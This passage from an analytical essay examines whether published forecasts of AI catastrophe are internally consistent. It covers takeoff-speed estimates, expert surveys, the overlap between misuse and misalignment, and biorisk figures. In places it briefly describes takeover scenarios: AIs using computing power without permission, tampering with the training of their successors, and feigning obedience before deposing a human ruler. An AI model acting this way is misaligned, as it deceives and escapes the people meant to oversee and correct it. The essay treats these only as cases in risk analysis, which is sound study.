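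These are group medians, so the limits are only a rough guide to what any one respondent could believe. Grace and colleagues report no estimate of the risk if an explosion happens. They also didn't ask respondents to explain how speed affects the danger, so there is no stated reasoning to compare with the ranges.

An older survey of experts by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, from 2012 and 2013, puts almost no limit on the risk of catastrophe given a fast takeoff. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) gives a mean of 19% for superintelligence within two years of human-level AI and 18% for an existential catastrophe, so the risk given a fast takeoff could be as high as 0.18 / 0.19 = 95%. Among the Greek AI researchers in the sample, the median for a fast takeoff was 5% and the figure for catastrophe was 6%, which sets no limit at all. The ceiling rule is informative only when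 a forecaster thinks a fast takeoff is considerably more likely than a catastrophe.

### Start dates and durations

Many estimates quoted in discussions of takeoff speed are about when a takeoff will start. In a February 2025 interview, Greenblatt gave a 25% chance that AI could fully automate AI research within four years, and a 50% chance within eight. Shortening these to "25 to 50% within four to eight years" can make them look like one vague estimate. Neither estimate implies a fast takeoff, because progress might barely accelerate after automation.

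Greenblatt's median estimate of the acceleration was about 20 times the current rate of progress, for somewhere between a few months and a few years. He also gave a one-in-four chance that progress would be at most barely faster than before. If the size of the acceleration doesn't depend on the date, his estimates imply a 25% chance (0.50 × 0.50) that automation arrives within eight years and speeds up progress at least 20-fold, and a 12.5% chance (0.50 × 0.25) that it arrives in that time but speeds up progress barely or not at all.

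He didn't publish a risk estimate for the 20-fold case. His reasoning suggests the risk is high, because he worries that AIs could use computing power without permission, or tamper with the training of their successors, while too much is happening for people to follow. His closest estimates are for different levels of political will, and range from 7% with a slow, controlled takeoff and ten years of safety work to 75% with almost no effort. But these scenarios differ in both speed and effort, so the 68-point gap can't be attributed to speed alone.

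The forecasting site Metaculus asks its users how long after the first "weak" AGI, which it defines by a set of tests, superintelligence will arrive. A median answer gives only one point on a forecaster's probability distribution. Someone whose median is two years must think a takeoff of less than a year is no more than 50% likely, but they could put it at 5% or at 45%. If they also put the overall chance of catastrophe at 10%, the 5% figure would allow any risk of catastrophe given a fast takeoff, while the 45% figure would limit that risk to at most 22%. The question doesn't cover catastrophe, so it provides only one of the two estimates needed for the comparison.

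The forum user who asked Shlegeris about extinction also asked him the Metaculus question. Shlegeris declined to answer because he worried that the answer would depend on "finicky details" of the definitions, but he said his views on the speed of takeoff were similar to the AI Futures Project's model. He has therefore given a view on speed and a 35% chance of AI takeover within ten years, but no estimate of the risk if takeoff happens at that speed.

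Christiano's November 2026 figures give a tighter result. For the next year, he put the chance of superintelligence at one in three and the risk of takeover at "significantly more than" 10%. If both figures are conditional on development not slowing down, and a takeover requires superintelligence, then he must put the risk of takeover at more than 0.10 / 0.33 = 30% if superintelligence arrives that soon. This is a lower limit because every takeover in that year would have to involve superintelligence.

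### The AI Futures Project's conditional estimates

The AI Futures Project defines takeoff as the period from an "Automated Coder", an AI that fully automates software engineering, to an AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. In Gan's scenario, this takeoff lasts 18 months at full speed. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project updated the part of its model that predicts when takeoff begins. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time for the length of tasks AI can complete from 5.5 months to 4, which raises yearly growth from about 4.5-fold to eightfold. An earlier start may leave less time to prepare, but the update alone doesn't determine how dangerous the takeoff would be.

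Unlike most forecasters, the group has published conditional estimates:

| Path | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Full speed | 75% |
| Companies must first make a documented case that their systems are safe | 40% |
| Plan A, an internationally verified slowdown | roughly 15% |

The first two figures come from a worked example in the group's proposals. The third is Kokotajlo's, from an interview that Rodriguez and Cox summarize. Rodriguez and Cox also report that the group thinks Plan A, or something like it, is 5–20% likely.

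Kokotajlo's headline estimate, which he gave on *The Daily Show*, is 70%. That fits these figures only if Plan A is at most about 8% likely and almost none of the other futures have the 40% risk. Suppose every future without Plan A carried the full 75% risk. If Plan A is 5% likely, the total is 0.05 × 15 + 0.95 × 75 = 72%. If it is 20% likely, the upper end of the authors' range, the total is 63%, seven points below Kokotajlo's estimate.

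These estimates are compatible, but only narrowly. The 75% covers only loss of control during the takeoff, so later dangers and deliberate misuse could raise the total. The range for Plan A comes from several authors, and Kokotajlo may favour the lower end. He also gave his 70% in a spoken answer, with no time horizon.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), an economic model of competition between AI companies, uses the 75% as its main assumption and 25% as a cautious alternative. The 25% is the probability that Samotsvety, a forecasting group, gave in 2022 for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100. According to the paper, the risk in a full-speed takeoff should be higher than an estimate that covers every kind of future. This is valid for any one forecaster who thinks full speed is more dangerous than the alternatives, but Samotsvety and the AI Futures Project are different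 groups and may disagree about the danger at every speed.

Anyone who accepts both the 75% and Samotsvety's 25% must put the probability of a full-speed takeoff by 2100 at no more than one third. With the researchers' headline estimates of 5% to 10%, the limit drops to between 7% and 13%. Someone who expects a full-speed takeoff and shares the researchers' median headline estimate must therefore reject the 75%.

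The choice also matters for policy. In the paper's model, a common rule for all companies lowers the risk from 75% to 5.8%, a drop of 69 percentage points. If the risk at full speed is 25%, the rule lowers it to 3.8%, a drop of 21 points.

### Asking for the risk at each speed

Researchers could avoid most of these calculations by asking people for the conditional risk. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) recommends building forecasts around conditional questions, since a decision-maker can learn little from a single probability about what any action would change. It also calls for independent researchers to stress-test influential models of takeoff.

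The closest thing to a direct study comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. The institute also ran the Persuasion Tournament. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers an early round on the idea that AI-driven research could lead to an explosion of capabilities, but the questions were about topics such as company valuations, hiring and data centres. In May and June 2026, panellists estimated the risk at different speeds of AI progress, and *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the results.

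A catastrophe in this survey means that AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by then. These are the experts' medians:

| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Ratio |
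|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress raises the risk because policymakers and society have less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective laws first.

The dates suggest that the experts weren't thinking only of a short period of danger. In the rapid scenario, about half of the risk by 2100 comes after 2050, at least two decades after AI has caught up with the best humans. Subtracting medians gives a rough figure, but if too little time to adapt were the whole problem, we would expect more of the risk to come early.

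The panellists also estimated the risk of an equally deadly catastrophe from any cause. In the rapid scenario, the median was 15% by 2100, and the typical expert attributed 67% of their total to AI. In the slow scenario, the typical share was about 30%, and dividing the 2% AI risk by that share gives a total of nearly 7%. That leaves about 5% for other causes in each scenario. Dividing medians gives only a rough estimate, but the experts seem to have thought that the speed of progress would affect the risk from AI and barely change the risk from other causes.

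LEAP's "rapid" scenario describes how capable AI is in 2030, not how quickly it got there, so it isn't the same as a fast takeoff. AI could reach that level through steady progress since 2025. In the slow scenario, AI could stagnate until 2045 and then go from human level to superintelligence in three months. The 2% risk by 2100 includes such futures, so the fivefold ratio may understate how much more dangerous the experts think a fast takeoff would be. It could also overstate the difference if they were mainly worried about how capable AI becomes.

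If the risk with moderate progress is between the other two, anyone who accepts the experts' median conditional estimates must put the overall risk by 2100 between 2% and 10%. In the Persuasion Tournament, which used almost the same definition of catastrophe, the median expert gave 12%. One person could consistently hold all three estimates only if they thought moderate progress was the most dangerous kind. However, the tournament involved a different group of experts and took place four years earlier.

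LEAP's 10% and the AI Futures Project's 75% differ partly because they are estimates of different events, since people can lose control of the world without a tenth of them dying. But if both figures applied to the same futures, at most 13% of takeovers could kill that many people by 2100. Greenblatt expects a takeover to kill around half of all people on average, so anyone who shares his view has to reject either the 10% or the 75%.

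### The 23% that was not a probability

LEAP's best-known figure on the speed of AI progress is 23%. The Forecasting Research Institute had asked panellists to predict what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid progress" as the best description of what had happened, and 23% was the average answer. The Institute hadn't asked for a probability, but in 2025 it first reported the figure as the average expert's estimate of the chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. Gizmodo then repeated it as the experts' odds on the timeline that technology leaders predict.

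Users of the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out the difference in November 2025, and the Institute had corrected its report by early December. The new wording is that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

A predicted share of votes can't be converted into a probability without knowing how the forecaster expects the panel to behave. These four invented forecasters would all answer 23%:

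| Chance of rapid progress | Share choosing "rapid" if it happens | Share choosing "rapid" if it doesn't | Expected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 23% | 23% |
| 10% | 95% | 15% | 23% |
| 23% | 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 40% | 50% | 5% | 23% |

Only the third forecaster's answer equals their probability, because they expect the panel to be unanimous and right. Someone who took the 23% as a probability and multiplied it by the 10% risk from the 2026 survey would conclude that rapid progress contributes 2.3 percentage points to the headline estimate. For the four forecasters in the table, the true contributions would be 0, 1, 2.3 and 4 points.

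The published average is even harder to interpret because some panellists probably misread the question. At least one superforecaster said he had answered as if it asked for a probability. Panellists also had to choose the closest of three scenarios, so a vote for "rapid" needn't mean that everything in that scenario had happened.

The Institute asked about votes because people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast progress was, but anyone can count the panel's answers and score the predictions. One of the report's authors also argued that the mistake had little effect on its main findings, which rested on several other questions. That is reasonable for the report as a whole, but readers were especially likely to treat the 23% as the probability of very fast progress, because it was the closest figure to one in the report.

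In spring 2026 LEAP asked for a probability that can be scored, the chance that more than half of the panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gave 80%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The median date, 2050, is conditional on this happening. Someone who held both views would put the chance of agreement at 40% by 2050 (0.80 × 0.50) and at 50% some time between 2050 and 2065.

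### Correlation across people

Among the AI safety leaders who answered the February 2026 summit survey, those who expected AGI sooner tended to give a higher risk (r = −0.25 between the expected date of AGI and the estimated risk). This correlation can't establish that these leaders think an early AGI would be more dangerous, because it compares different people's overall views. That would require conditional estimates, which describe how one person's estimate of the risk would change if AGI arrived early.

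The two can even point in opposite directions. Here are two invented forecasters:

| | Chance of AGI before 2035 | Risk if AGI comes before 2035 | Risk if it comes later or never | Headline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 80% | 50% | 60% | 52% |
| Eric | 20% | 10% | 20% | 18% |

Dana expects AGI sooner and gives the higher headline estimate, so the correlation between date and risk is negative. But both of them think the risk would be ten percentage points lower if AGI came early, perhaps because AI would have fewer chips and robots to use. Dana is more worried than Eric whatever the date. A survey would also show no correlation between date and risk if everyone expected AGI in the same year, even if they all thought an early AGI would double the risk.

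Part of the correlation could also come from the time horizon. The summit question covered catastrophe before 2100, so someone who expects AGI in 2090 would count only ten years of danger. That person would give a lower estimate than someone who expects AGI in 2030, even if both thought it was equally dangerous.

The correlation is weak (r = −0.25), with differences in expected dates accounting for about 6% of the variation in risk estimates. If all 59 respondents answered both questions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.48 to just above zero. The dates also refer to the arrival of AGI, and a person can expect AGI in 2030 followed by a slow takeoff, or in 2060 followed by a fast one. Even a strong correlation would therefore not be evidence about takeoff speed.

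The same caution applies to shares of a group. Epoch AI, a research organisation, describes 421 people who forecast AI progress for 2025. Half of them expected machines that outperform people at every task by 2030, and three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes, so at least a quarter must have held both views. But the first figure doesn't mean that the group saw a 50% chance of such machines by 2030, because if everyone had put the chance at 55%, the whole group would have expected them by then. To find out whether the forecasters thought an early arrival would be more dangerous, someone would have to ask each of them for the risk if the machines arrived by 2030 and the risk if they arrived later.

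## Do the misuse and misalignment routes add up to the total?

The probabilities of catastrophe from misuse and from misalignment add up to the total only if every catastrophe belongs to exactly one route, and many plausible catastrophes belong to both or neither. Few forecasters publish a total estimate and a figure for each route. Researchers have instead published lists of causes, shares of the risk and estimates for much smaller disasters, and readers can easily mistake these for the probability of catastrophe by each route.

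### Catastrophes that fit both routes

A month after OpenAI released GPT-4, an open-source project used it to build ChaosGPT, an autonomous agent instructed to "destroy humanity". *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) reports that the agent looked up nuclear weapons and posted tweets, but couldn't make long-term plans or survive on its own. If a more capable successor killed everyone, that would be misuse, because someone told it to, and arguably also misalignment, because the company that trained the model never intended it to have that aim. The paper discusses such cases under both malicious use and rogue AI.

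A coup can also fit both routes. If a general seizes power with AI-run drones and surveillance, and the AI obeys throughout, the result is misuse. But if the AI was only pretending to obey and later gets rid of the general, the catastrophe needed both the general's ambition and the AI's unintended aims.

Ruth, the invented forecaster from earlier, gave 5% for a catastrophe that involves misalignment alone, 2% for misuse alone and 3% for both together. What she reports for each route depends on how she assigns the 3%:

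| Rule for mixed cases | Misalignment | Misuse | Both | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count them under each route | 8% | 5% | – | 13% |
| Misuse, if anyone meant to do harm | 5% | 5% | – | 10% |
| Misalignment, if the AI had unintended aims | 8% | 2% | – | 10% |
| Half to each | 6.5% | 3.5% | – | 10% |
| A category of their own | 5% | 2% | 3% | 10% |

Misuse makes up between a fifth and a half of her 10% total, depending on the rule, although her beliefs are the same in every row. Two forecasters who disagree about how much misuse matters should therefore check that they are using the same rule. Mixing rules can also leave out part of the risk. A reader who adds the 5% for misalignment from the second row to the 2% for misuse from the third gets 7% instead of 10%, because neither figure includes the mixed cases.

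### Four causes and five categories

Hendrycks and colleagues sort the dangers of AI into four groups by cause. Malicious use is deliberate harm. An AI race pushes companies and militaries to deploy unsafe systems. Organizational risks are accidents at organizations that build or run AI, and rogue AIs are systems that people fail to control.

One catastrophe can have several of these four causes. In an example from Hendrycks and colleagues, a race leads a company to spend less on security, its AI leaks, and someone with bad intentions gets hold of it. If the AI then escaped that person's control, all four causes would be present. The probabilities of the four causes would add up to four times the total if every catastrophe had all of them. Hendrycks and colleagues chose the categories to show where people could intervene, and they can overlap and still do that.

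*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts the ways AI could lead to the killing of all or almost all humans into five categories. The deaths are either unintentional or result from an intent to kill held by a state, another institution, an individual or an AI. An event that fits several categories goes into the earliest one on that list. Each event therefore counts exactly once, and a forecaster could add up the five probabilities to get the total risk of omnicide. The paper gives no probabilities.

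AI comes last on the list, so it includes only the cases that no earlier category covers. If a terrorist releases an uncontrolled agent that kills everyone, the deaths count under individuals. As in the law of murder, intent to kill some people also counts as intent for the wider deaths that result. If a state means to kill some enemy soldiers and its drones escalate the war until almost nobody is left, the omnicide counts as intentional and falls under states. For Ruth's mixed cases, this is close to the rule in the second row of the table.

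Misalignment doesn't fall under a single category in this scheme. In the story that illustrates unintentional omnicide, robots come to dominate the economy and politics, solar panels replace farmland, and most people starve although nobody set out to kill them. Many researchers would call that a failure of alignment. The rule is also open to interpretation. In the story filed under AI, the machines harvest the last humans for building material and fuel, but only after a world war in which people fought on both sides. A strict reader could file this story under those people's intent to kill, which comes earlier on the list.

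The partition covers only killing. It excludes extinction through falling birth rates and futures in which people live on under permanent AI control. Greenblatt expects only about a quarter of AI takeovers to end in extinction, so much of a typical takeover estimate would fall outside the partition. An estimate of existential catastrophe would need at least one more category.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) lists about half a dozen other schemes and describes the choice of categories as "fairly subjective". One has two pathways and groups accidents with misuse, while another has separate headings for malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The same laboratory accident could raise the estimate for misuse in the first scheme and for malfunctions in the second.

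### Shares of an assumed catastrophe

Forecasters can leave the headline estimate aside by assuming that a catastrophe happens and dividing 100% among the ways it could come about. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, report that they asked 135 AI safety and governance researchers to do this in August 2020, and that 75 replied. The survey offered five scenarios and an "other" option:

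| Scenario | What happens | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | One AI with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world | – |
| Influence-seeking AIs | Several AIs, accidentally trained to seek influence, fail catastrophically once they are capable enough | – |
| Easy-to-measure goals | AIs pursue what is easy to measure, and people permanently lose some influence over the future | Cases that fit either scenario above |
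| War | People fight a war that would not have been catastrophic without AI | – |
| Misuse | Someone intentionally misuses AI | Misuse in a war that AI helped to bring about |

The median was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five scenarios and 20% for "other", and the means were between 15% and 18% for the five and 25% for "other". By the means, the three misalignment scenarios (the first three in the table) account for about half of the risk, war and misuse together for about a third, and everything else for a quarter. Most of the "other" scenarios that respondents described had no public write-up. Unless all of those scenarios are forms of misuse or misalignment, the two routes add up to well under the total.

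Multiplying a scenario's share of the risk by the total risk estimate gives the probability of that scenario. If Ruth accepted 15% as the share for misuse, misuse would contribute 1.5 percentage points to her 10% total. If she also counted war as misuse, the contribution would be at least 3 points. The shares don't limit the total, since someone who puts it at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% could give the same shares.

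The published means add up to at least 103%. Rounding could explain the excess, but so could an instruction to skip any scenario the respondent had thought about for less than an hour. Respondents who skipped one and divided the full 100% among the rest would have raised the other means. The medians don't add up either, as is usual with medians. Those for the three misalignment scenarios add up to between 30% and 37.5%, but the median of respondents' own totals for the three was 50%.

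The exclusions in the table remove only some of the overlap between scenarios. A case in which someone deliberately unleashes a hostile superintelligence still fits both the first scenario and the last. Respondents had to decide for themselves where to count such cases, so two people who gave misuse the same share may have had different futures in mind. Clarke later acknowledged that the scenarios overlap.

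*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* also counted any catastrophe as "due to AI" if humanity could have avoided it by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy pointed out that this includes a nuclear war in 2050 that a well-aligned AI would have prevented, if someone had built one. One of the survey's organisers replied that they had meant to include cases like this but hadn't made that clear. Such a war would involve neither misused nor misaligned AI.

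The averages also don't show how much respondents disagreed. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave 70% or more, while 96% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least one scenario. The median respondent rated their confidence at 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

### Twenty-four risks and the chance of at least one

The survey of 272 experts that Scribner charts compares risks on a much larger scale. Saeri, Graham and colleagues ran it in late 2025 and reported it in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It was a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. For each risk, the experts divided 100% probability among five levels of harm by September 2030, from negligible to catastrophic. Assuming business as usual, they gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm.

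The chance that at least one of the risks turns catastrophic depends on how much they overlap:

| Assumption | Chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 |
|---|---|
| 18 risks at exactly 10% that always occur together | 10% |
| The likeliest risk includes all the others | 21.5% |
| 18 independent risks at exactly 10% | 85% |
| 24 independent risks at their published figures or minimums | 93% |

The 85% is 1 − 0.9¹⁸. The last row uses the five figures in the study's main table, which run from 12.8% for false information to 21.5% for dangerous capabilities. It uses 10% for each of the other 13 risks above 10%, and 5% for each of the remaining six. Saeri and colleagues warn against inferring a high chance of at least one catastrophe, because they didn't ask for that probability and the risks are probably correlated.

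But complete overlap is hard to believe. The probabilities used in the last row add up to 250%, so an average of 2.5 of the 24 risks would turn catastrophic by 2030. If the chance of any catastrophe were only 21.5%, the futures with at least one would have to average nearly 12 (2.5 / 0.215). Some overlap is possible, because several of the listed risks are conditions that make disasters more likely. An engineered plague could count under weapons, dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics and governance failure, but it is harder to see how it would also count under environmental harm and the devaluation of human creativity.

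The study gives 21% for "weapons and cyberattacks", which covers people who deliberately use AI to cause mass harm, and about 17% for AI misalignment. The total for the two routes is therefore between 21% and 38%, or 34% if they are independent. The 21.5% for dangerous capabilities can't simply be added because that risk overlaps with both routes, even though the 24 categories were meant to be mutually exclusive, according to a supplement to the study.

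This set of figures may not match any single expert's views. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 of them rated each one. Specialists may also be unusually worried about their own subject, which would inflate every figure.

The biggest obstacle to using these figures in an extinction estimate is the threshold for "catastrophic". More than a million deaths would meet it, but so would $100 billion in financial losses with no deaths, or a global loss of privacy. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because some of the risks already cause more damage than that every year. They note that forecasting tournaments with a threshold of about 800 million deaths produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. Those estimates are consistent with the 21.5%, and even the 85% is compatible with a tiny risk of extinction.

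### The most likely cause

In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models the AI Impacts survey's general question about extinction or permanent disempowerment. The models' median answer was 10%, compared with 5% for the human researchers, and the middle 90% of their answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%. Each model also had to name one primary cause from Hendrycks and colleagues' list. On average, 88% of a model's answers named loss of control ("rogue AI"), 10% an AI race, 1% organizational failures, and a share that rounds to zero named malicious use.

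These shares measure how many forecasters named each cause as the most likely one, not how much risk they assigned to it, so multiplying the 10% by them could greatly understate the risk from misuse. If 100 forecasters all attributed 40% of the risk to loss of control, 35% to malicious use, 15% to a race and 10% to organizational failures, all of them would name loss of control as the most likely cause. None would name malicious use, although each attributed more than a third of the risk to it.

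When someone names the most likely of four causes, their answer only loosely limits each cause's share of the risk. The chosen cause could have anywhere from 25%, if all four are tied, to 100%, and any other cause could have up to 50%. With a headline estimate of 10%, an answer of "rogue AI" is therefore compatible with up to 5 percentage points of risk from malicious use. For the same reason, the 88%, which is a share of answers, doesn't conflict with the 50% probability that the median researcher gave to misalignment scenarios in 2020.

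The wording of the prompt makes the answers even harder to interpret. Kauk first asked for the cause that would "most likely" be the primary one, but ended by asking for "the most important driver". Someone could consider a race the most important driver of a catastrophe in which AI escapes control. The prompt also listed the deliberate release of uncontrolled agents under malicious use, so a successor to ChaosGPT would count there and not under rogue AI. The choice of cause also wasn't very stable. Kauk ran each model five times at each of its settings, and all the runs named the same cause in only 72% of cases.

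The 241 models' opinions aren't independent. Kauk thinks their answers probably echo their training text, including published surveys, and 18% of the explanations referred to experts, polls or forecasters. The narrow spread around 10% may therefore reflect what people have written about AI risk more than anything the models could add.

### Epidemics and extinction

The best-defined estimates of misuse risk concern biology. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts and 22 skilled forecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimated the risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

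By the ceiling rule, anyone who held both estimates could give the condition at most a 0.3 / 1.5 = 20% chance. That fits the participants' forecasts, since most didn't expect AI to reach this level until after 2030. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 model had already matched the virologists by April 2025. Once the condition holds, 1.5% becomes the forecaster's overall estimate, unless they have also learned something reassuring.

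A later survey didn't show such a rise. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters for the probability of an outbreak in 2028 that causes 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median was again 0.3%, even though this event is slightly broader and AI had already passed the virology test. The forecasters then learned the results of a trial in which 5.2% of novices with access to AI completed three core laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. Among those who answered again, the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

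The two surveys had different respondents, so their results don't show that anyone contradicted themselves. The later group may have thought that a troubleshooting test is weak evidence of what an attacker could do, or expected safeguards to reduce the risk. In the earlier study, the median expert estimate of the risk was 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus, but 0.4% if there were also protections against tricking the models and compulsory screening of DNA orders.

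Adding these figures to an extinction estimate would be a serious error, because an epidemic that killed 100,000 people would leave more than 99.99% of humanity alive. At a steady 1.5% a year, the chance of such an epidemic within ten years is 14%, which is more than Ruth's estimate for all existential catastrophes by 2100. Some of the 1.5% is also unrelated to AI, and some may not be misuse, since Parry and colleagues count accidental laboratory leaks as "human-caused".

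*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* considers only deliberate attacks by one person. It puts the yearly chance of an epidemic from such an attack at 0.15%, rising to 1.0% if AI both adds 10 percentage points to the share of science graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza and helps them plan an attack. That rise corresponds to 12,000 extra expected deaths a year. Dividing the extra deaths by the 0.85-point rise in probability gives about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, which is far short of extinction.

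Even adding up a collection of such estimates wouldn't give the total for misuse, because the sum would leave out every attack that nobody modelled. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, recommend modelling a representative set of scenarios because there are too many combinations of attacker, target and method to cover them all.

To use an epidemic figure in an extinction estimate, a forecaster also needs the probability that such an epidemic would cause extinction. The 14% would contribute 0.014 percentage points if that probability were one in 1,000, and 1.4 points if it were one in ten.

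## How do forecasters reconcile scenario figures with a headline?

A forecaster whose scenario figures don't match their headline can change the headline, change the scenario estimates, add a remainder for unlisted scenarios, or treat the two answers as separate evidence and weight them. Ruth, for example, began with a 10% headline and a fast-takeoff branch that alone contributed 12%. A remainder wouldn't help her, because it can only add risk to a scenario total that already exceeds her headline. It suits forecasters whose headline is higher than the sum of their scenario estimates.

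Ruth could treat the 10% as her intuition and the 15.5% she calculated later as the output of a model, then average the two to get 12.75%. But her scenario estimates would still imply 15.5%, which wouldn't match the new headline either.

Examples of forecasters reconciling their scenario figures with a headline are hard to find in print, because they usually publish only their final figures. Carlsmith is a partial example, since he raised his headline estimate above 10% without revising his six premises.

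### Two forecasters who raised their headlines

McCaslin and colleagues looked for the nearer-term events that would most change people's forecasts of extinction by 2100. They turned their interviews into 75 precise questions, and eight superforecasters spent about a minute rating each one. The researchers then put 13 questions, two of them from Metaculus, into a longer survey. Eleven experts each answered a few of the 13. The superforecasters' average headline forecast was 0.25%, and the experts' was 16.8%.

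The researchers ranked the questions by "value of information", which measures how much a forecaster should expect the answer to change their estimate. An event that would greatly change the estimate still scores low if it is very unlikely. The top question for 2030 in both groups was whether AI systems would shut many people out of their bank accounts, elections, housing or other parts of ordinary life. One superforecaster gave this a 0.5% chance, but would raise the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. Those figures are consistent because the scenario contributes 0.005 × 0.10 = 0.05% to the risk, which is half of the 0.1% headline. Learning the answer would remove about 25% of this person's uncertainty about extinction, compared with a group average of under 4%.

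The same person's answers distort the group's averages. On average, the superforecasters gave the event a 16% chance and said it would multiply their risk by 13.4. No individual could consistently hold both views, because an event with a 16% chance can multiply the risk by at most 1 / 0.16 = 6.25.

Forecasters often failed the survey's consistency check at first. The survey asked for their headline estimate at the start and seems not to have let them change it later. If so, they had to lower their estimate of either the chance of the warning sign or the risk if it occurred, which makes this the clearest case of forecasters changing scenario figures to fit the headline.

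The early 2024 follow-up survey, which covered all 16 combinations of four warning signs, let forecasters revise their headlines. Its form showed each of the seven superforecasters the headline that their answers implied. Two raised their headlines, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%, and the other five kept theirs. McCaslin and colleagues point out that the two may have been reacting to events since the main survey in July 2023 rather than to the exercise, so this is only suggestive evidence that working through scenarios changes forecasters' minds.

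The group's average rose from 0.25% to 0.94%, which is more than the two revisions can explain. The eight original headlines add up to about 2 percentage points. Adding the two increases, which total 3.5 points, and dividing by seven gives at most 0.8%. The rest of the rise probably comes from the researchers averaging the scenario probabilities and the conditional risks separately before multiplying them. The combined figures put the chance of extinction at about 10% if all four warning signs appeared and 0.3% if none did.

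### Sceptics and worried experts

The eight superforecasters had already spent weeks arguing about AI risk in an "adversarial collaboration", in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it in April and May 2023 with 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, and 11 domain experts who were concerned about AI. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* reports that the concerned group put the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Neither group moved much toward the other.

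The participants also looked for questions, answerable by 2030, that would most change their minds. They expected the answer to one of the best questions to narrow their 20-point gap by only about one percentage point. The journalist Matthews concluded that a lack of information or of exposure to other views can't explain the disagreement, because the participants had so much of both that they would otherwise have moved further. That inference is reasonable for these 22 people, but the Institute chose them because they disagreed strongly, and less committed forecasters might have moved more.

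The groups were much closer on a broader question. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. At a constant rate, the sceptics' 0.12% by 2100 would grow to less than 2% over a thousand years, so a sceptic can consistently hold both estimates only if nearly all of the 30% comes from milder outcomes or from risks that rise after this century.

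The definition of catastrophe also kept the sceptics' figure low. A reader quoted the definition in the comments on *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why* (Robins, 2025). Apart from extinction, a disaster counted only if world output stayed below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for a million years. An AI takeover that left a few million people alive in a rich economy wouldn't count. In the same comments, Peter Wildeford, who took part in the study, recalled that many sceptics thought AI would matter enormously but doubted that it would kill everyone. Wildeford's own estimates were 20–30% for doom and under 5% for extinction. The gap between the groups might therefore have been smaller if the question had covered any permanent loss of control.

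### Samotsvety's remainder

Samotsvety (2022) published component and overall figures side by side. Eli Lifland, one of the group's founders, collected forecasts from 11 members, dropped the highest and lowest answer to each question and took the geometric mean of the odds. He also gave separate results for the five members who hadn't been heavily involved in effective altruism, the movement in which much of the concern about AI risk developed, before they joined:

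| Question | All 11 | The five | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI takes over by 2100 | 25% | 14% | 3–91.5% |
| Transformative AI by 2100 | 81% | 86% | 45–99.5% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 38% | 23% | 4–98% |
| AGI within 20 years | 32% | 26% | 10–70% |
| AGI by 2100 | 73% | 77% | 45–80% |

The answers in the top two rows assume that no other catastrophe happens before the AI in question arrives.

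The 38% assumes that AGI arrives and the 25% doesn't, so their ratio of about two thirds isn't takeover's share of the risk from AI. If a takeover requires transformative AI, its probability given such AI is 0.25 / 0.81 = 31%, or about four fifths of the 38%. The remaining seven percentage points are for other AI catastrophes. This fits Lifland's statement that such catastrophes were "a non-negligible consideration" for him, though he gave most weight to takeovers.

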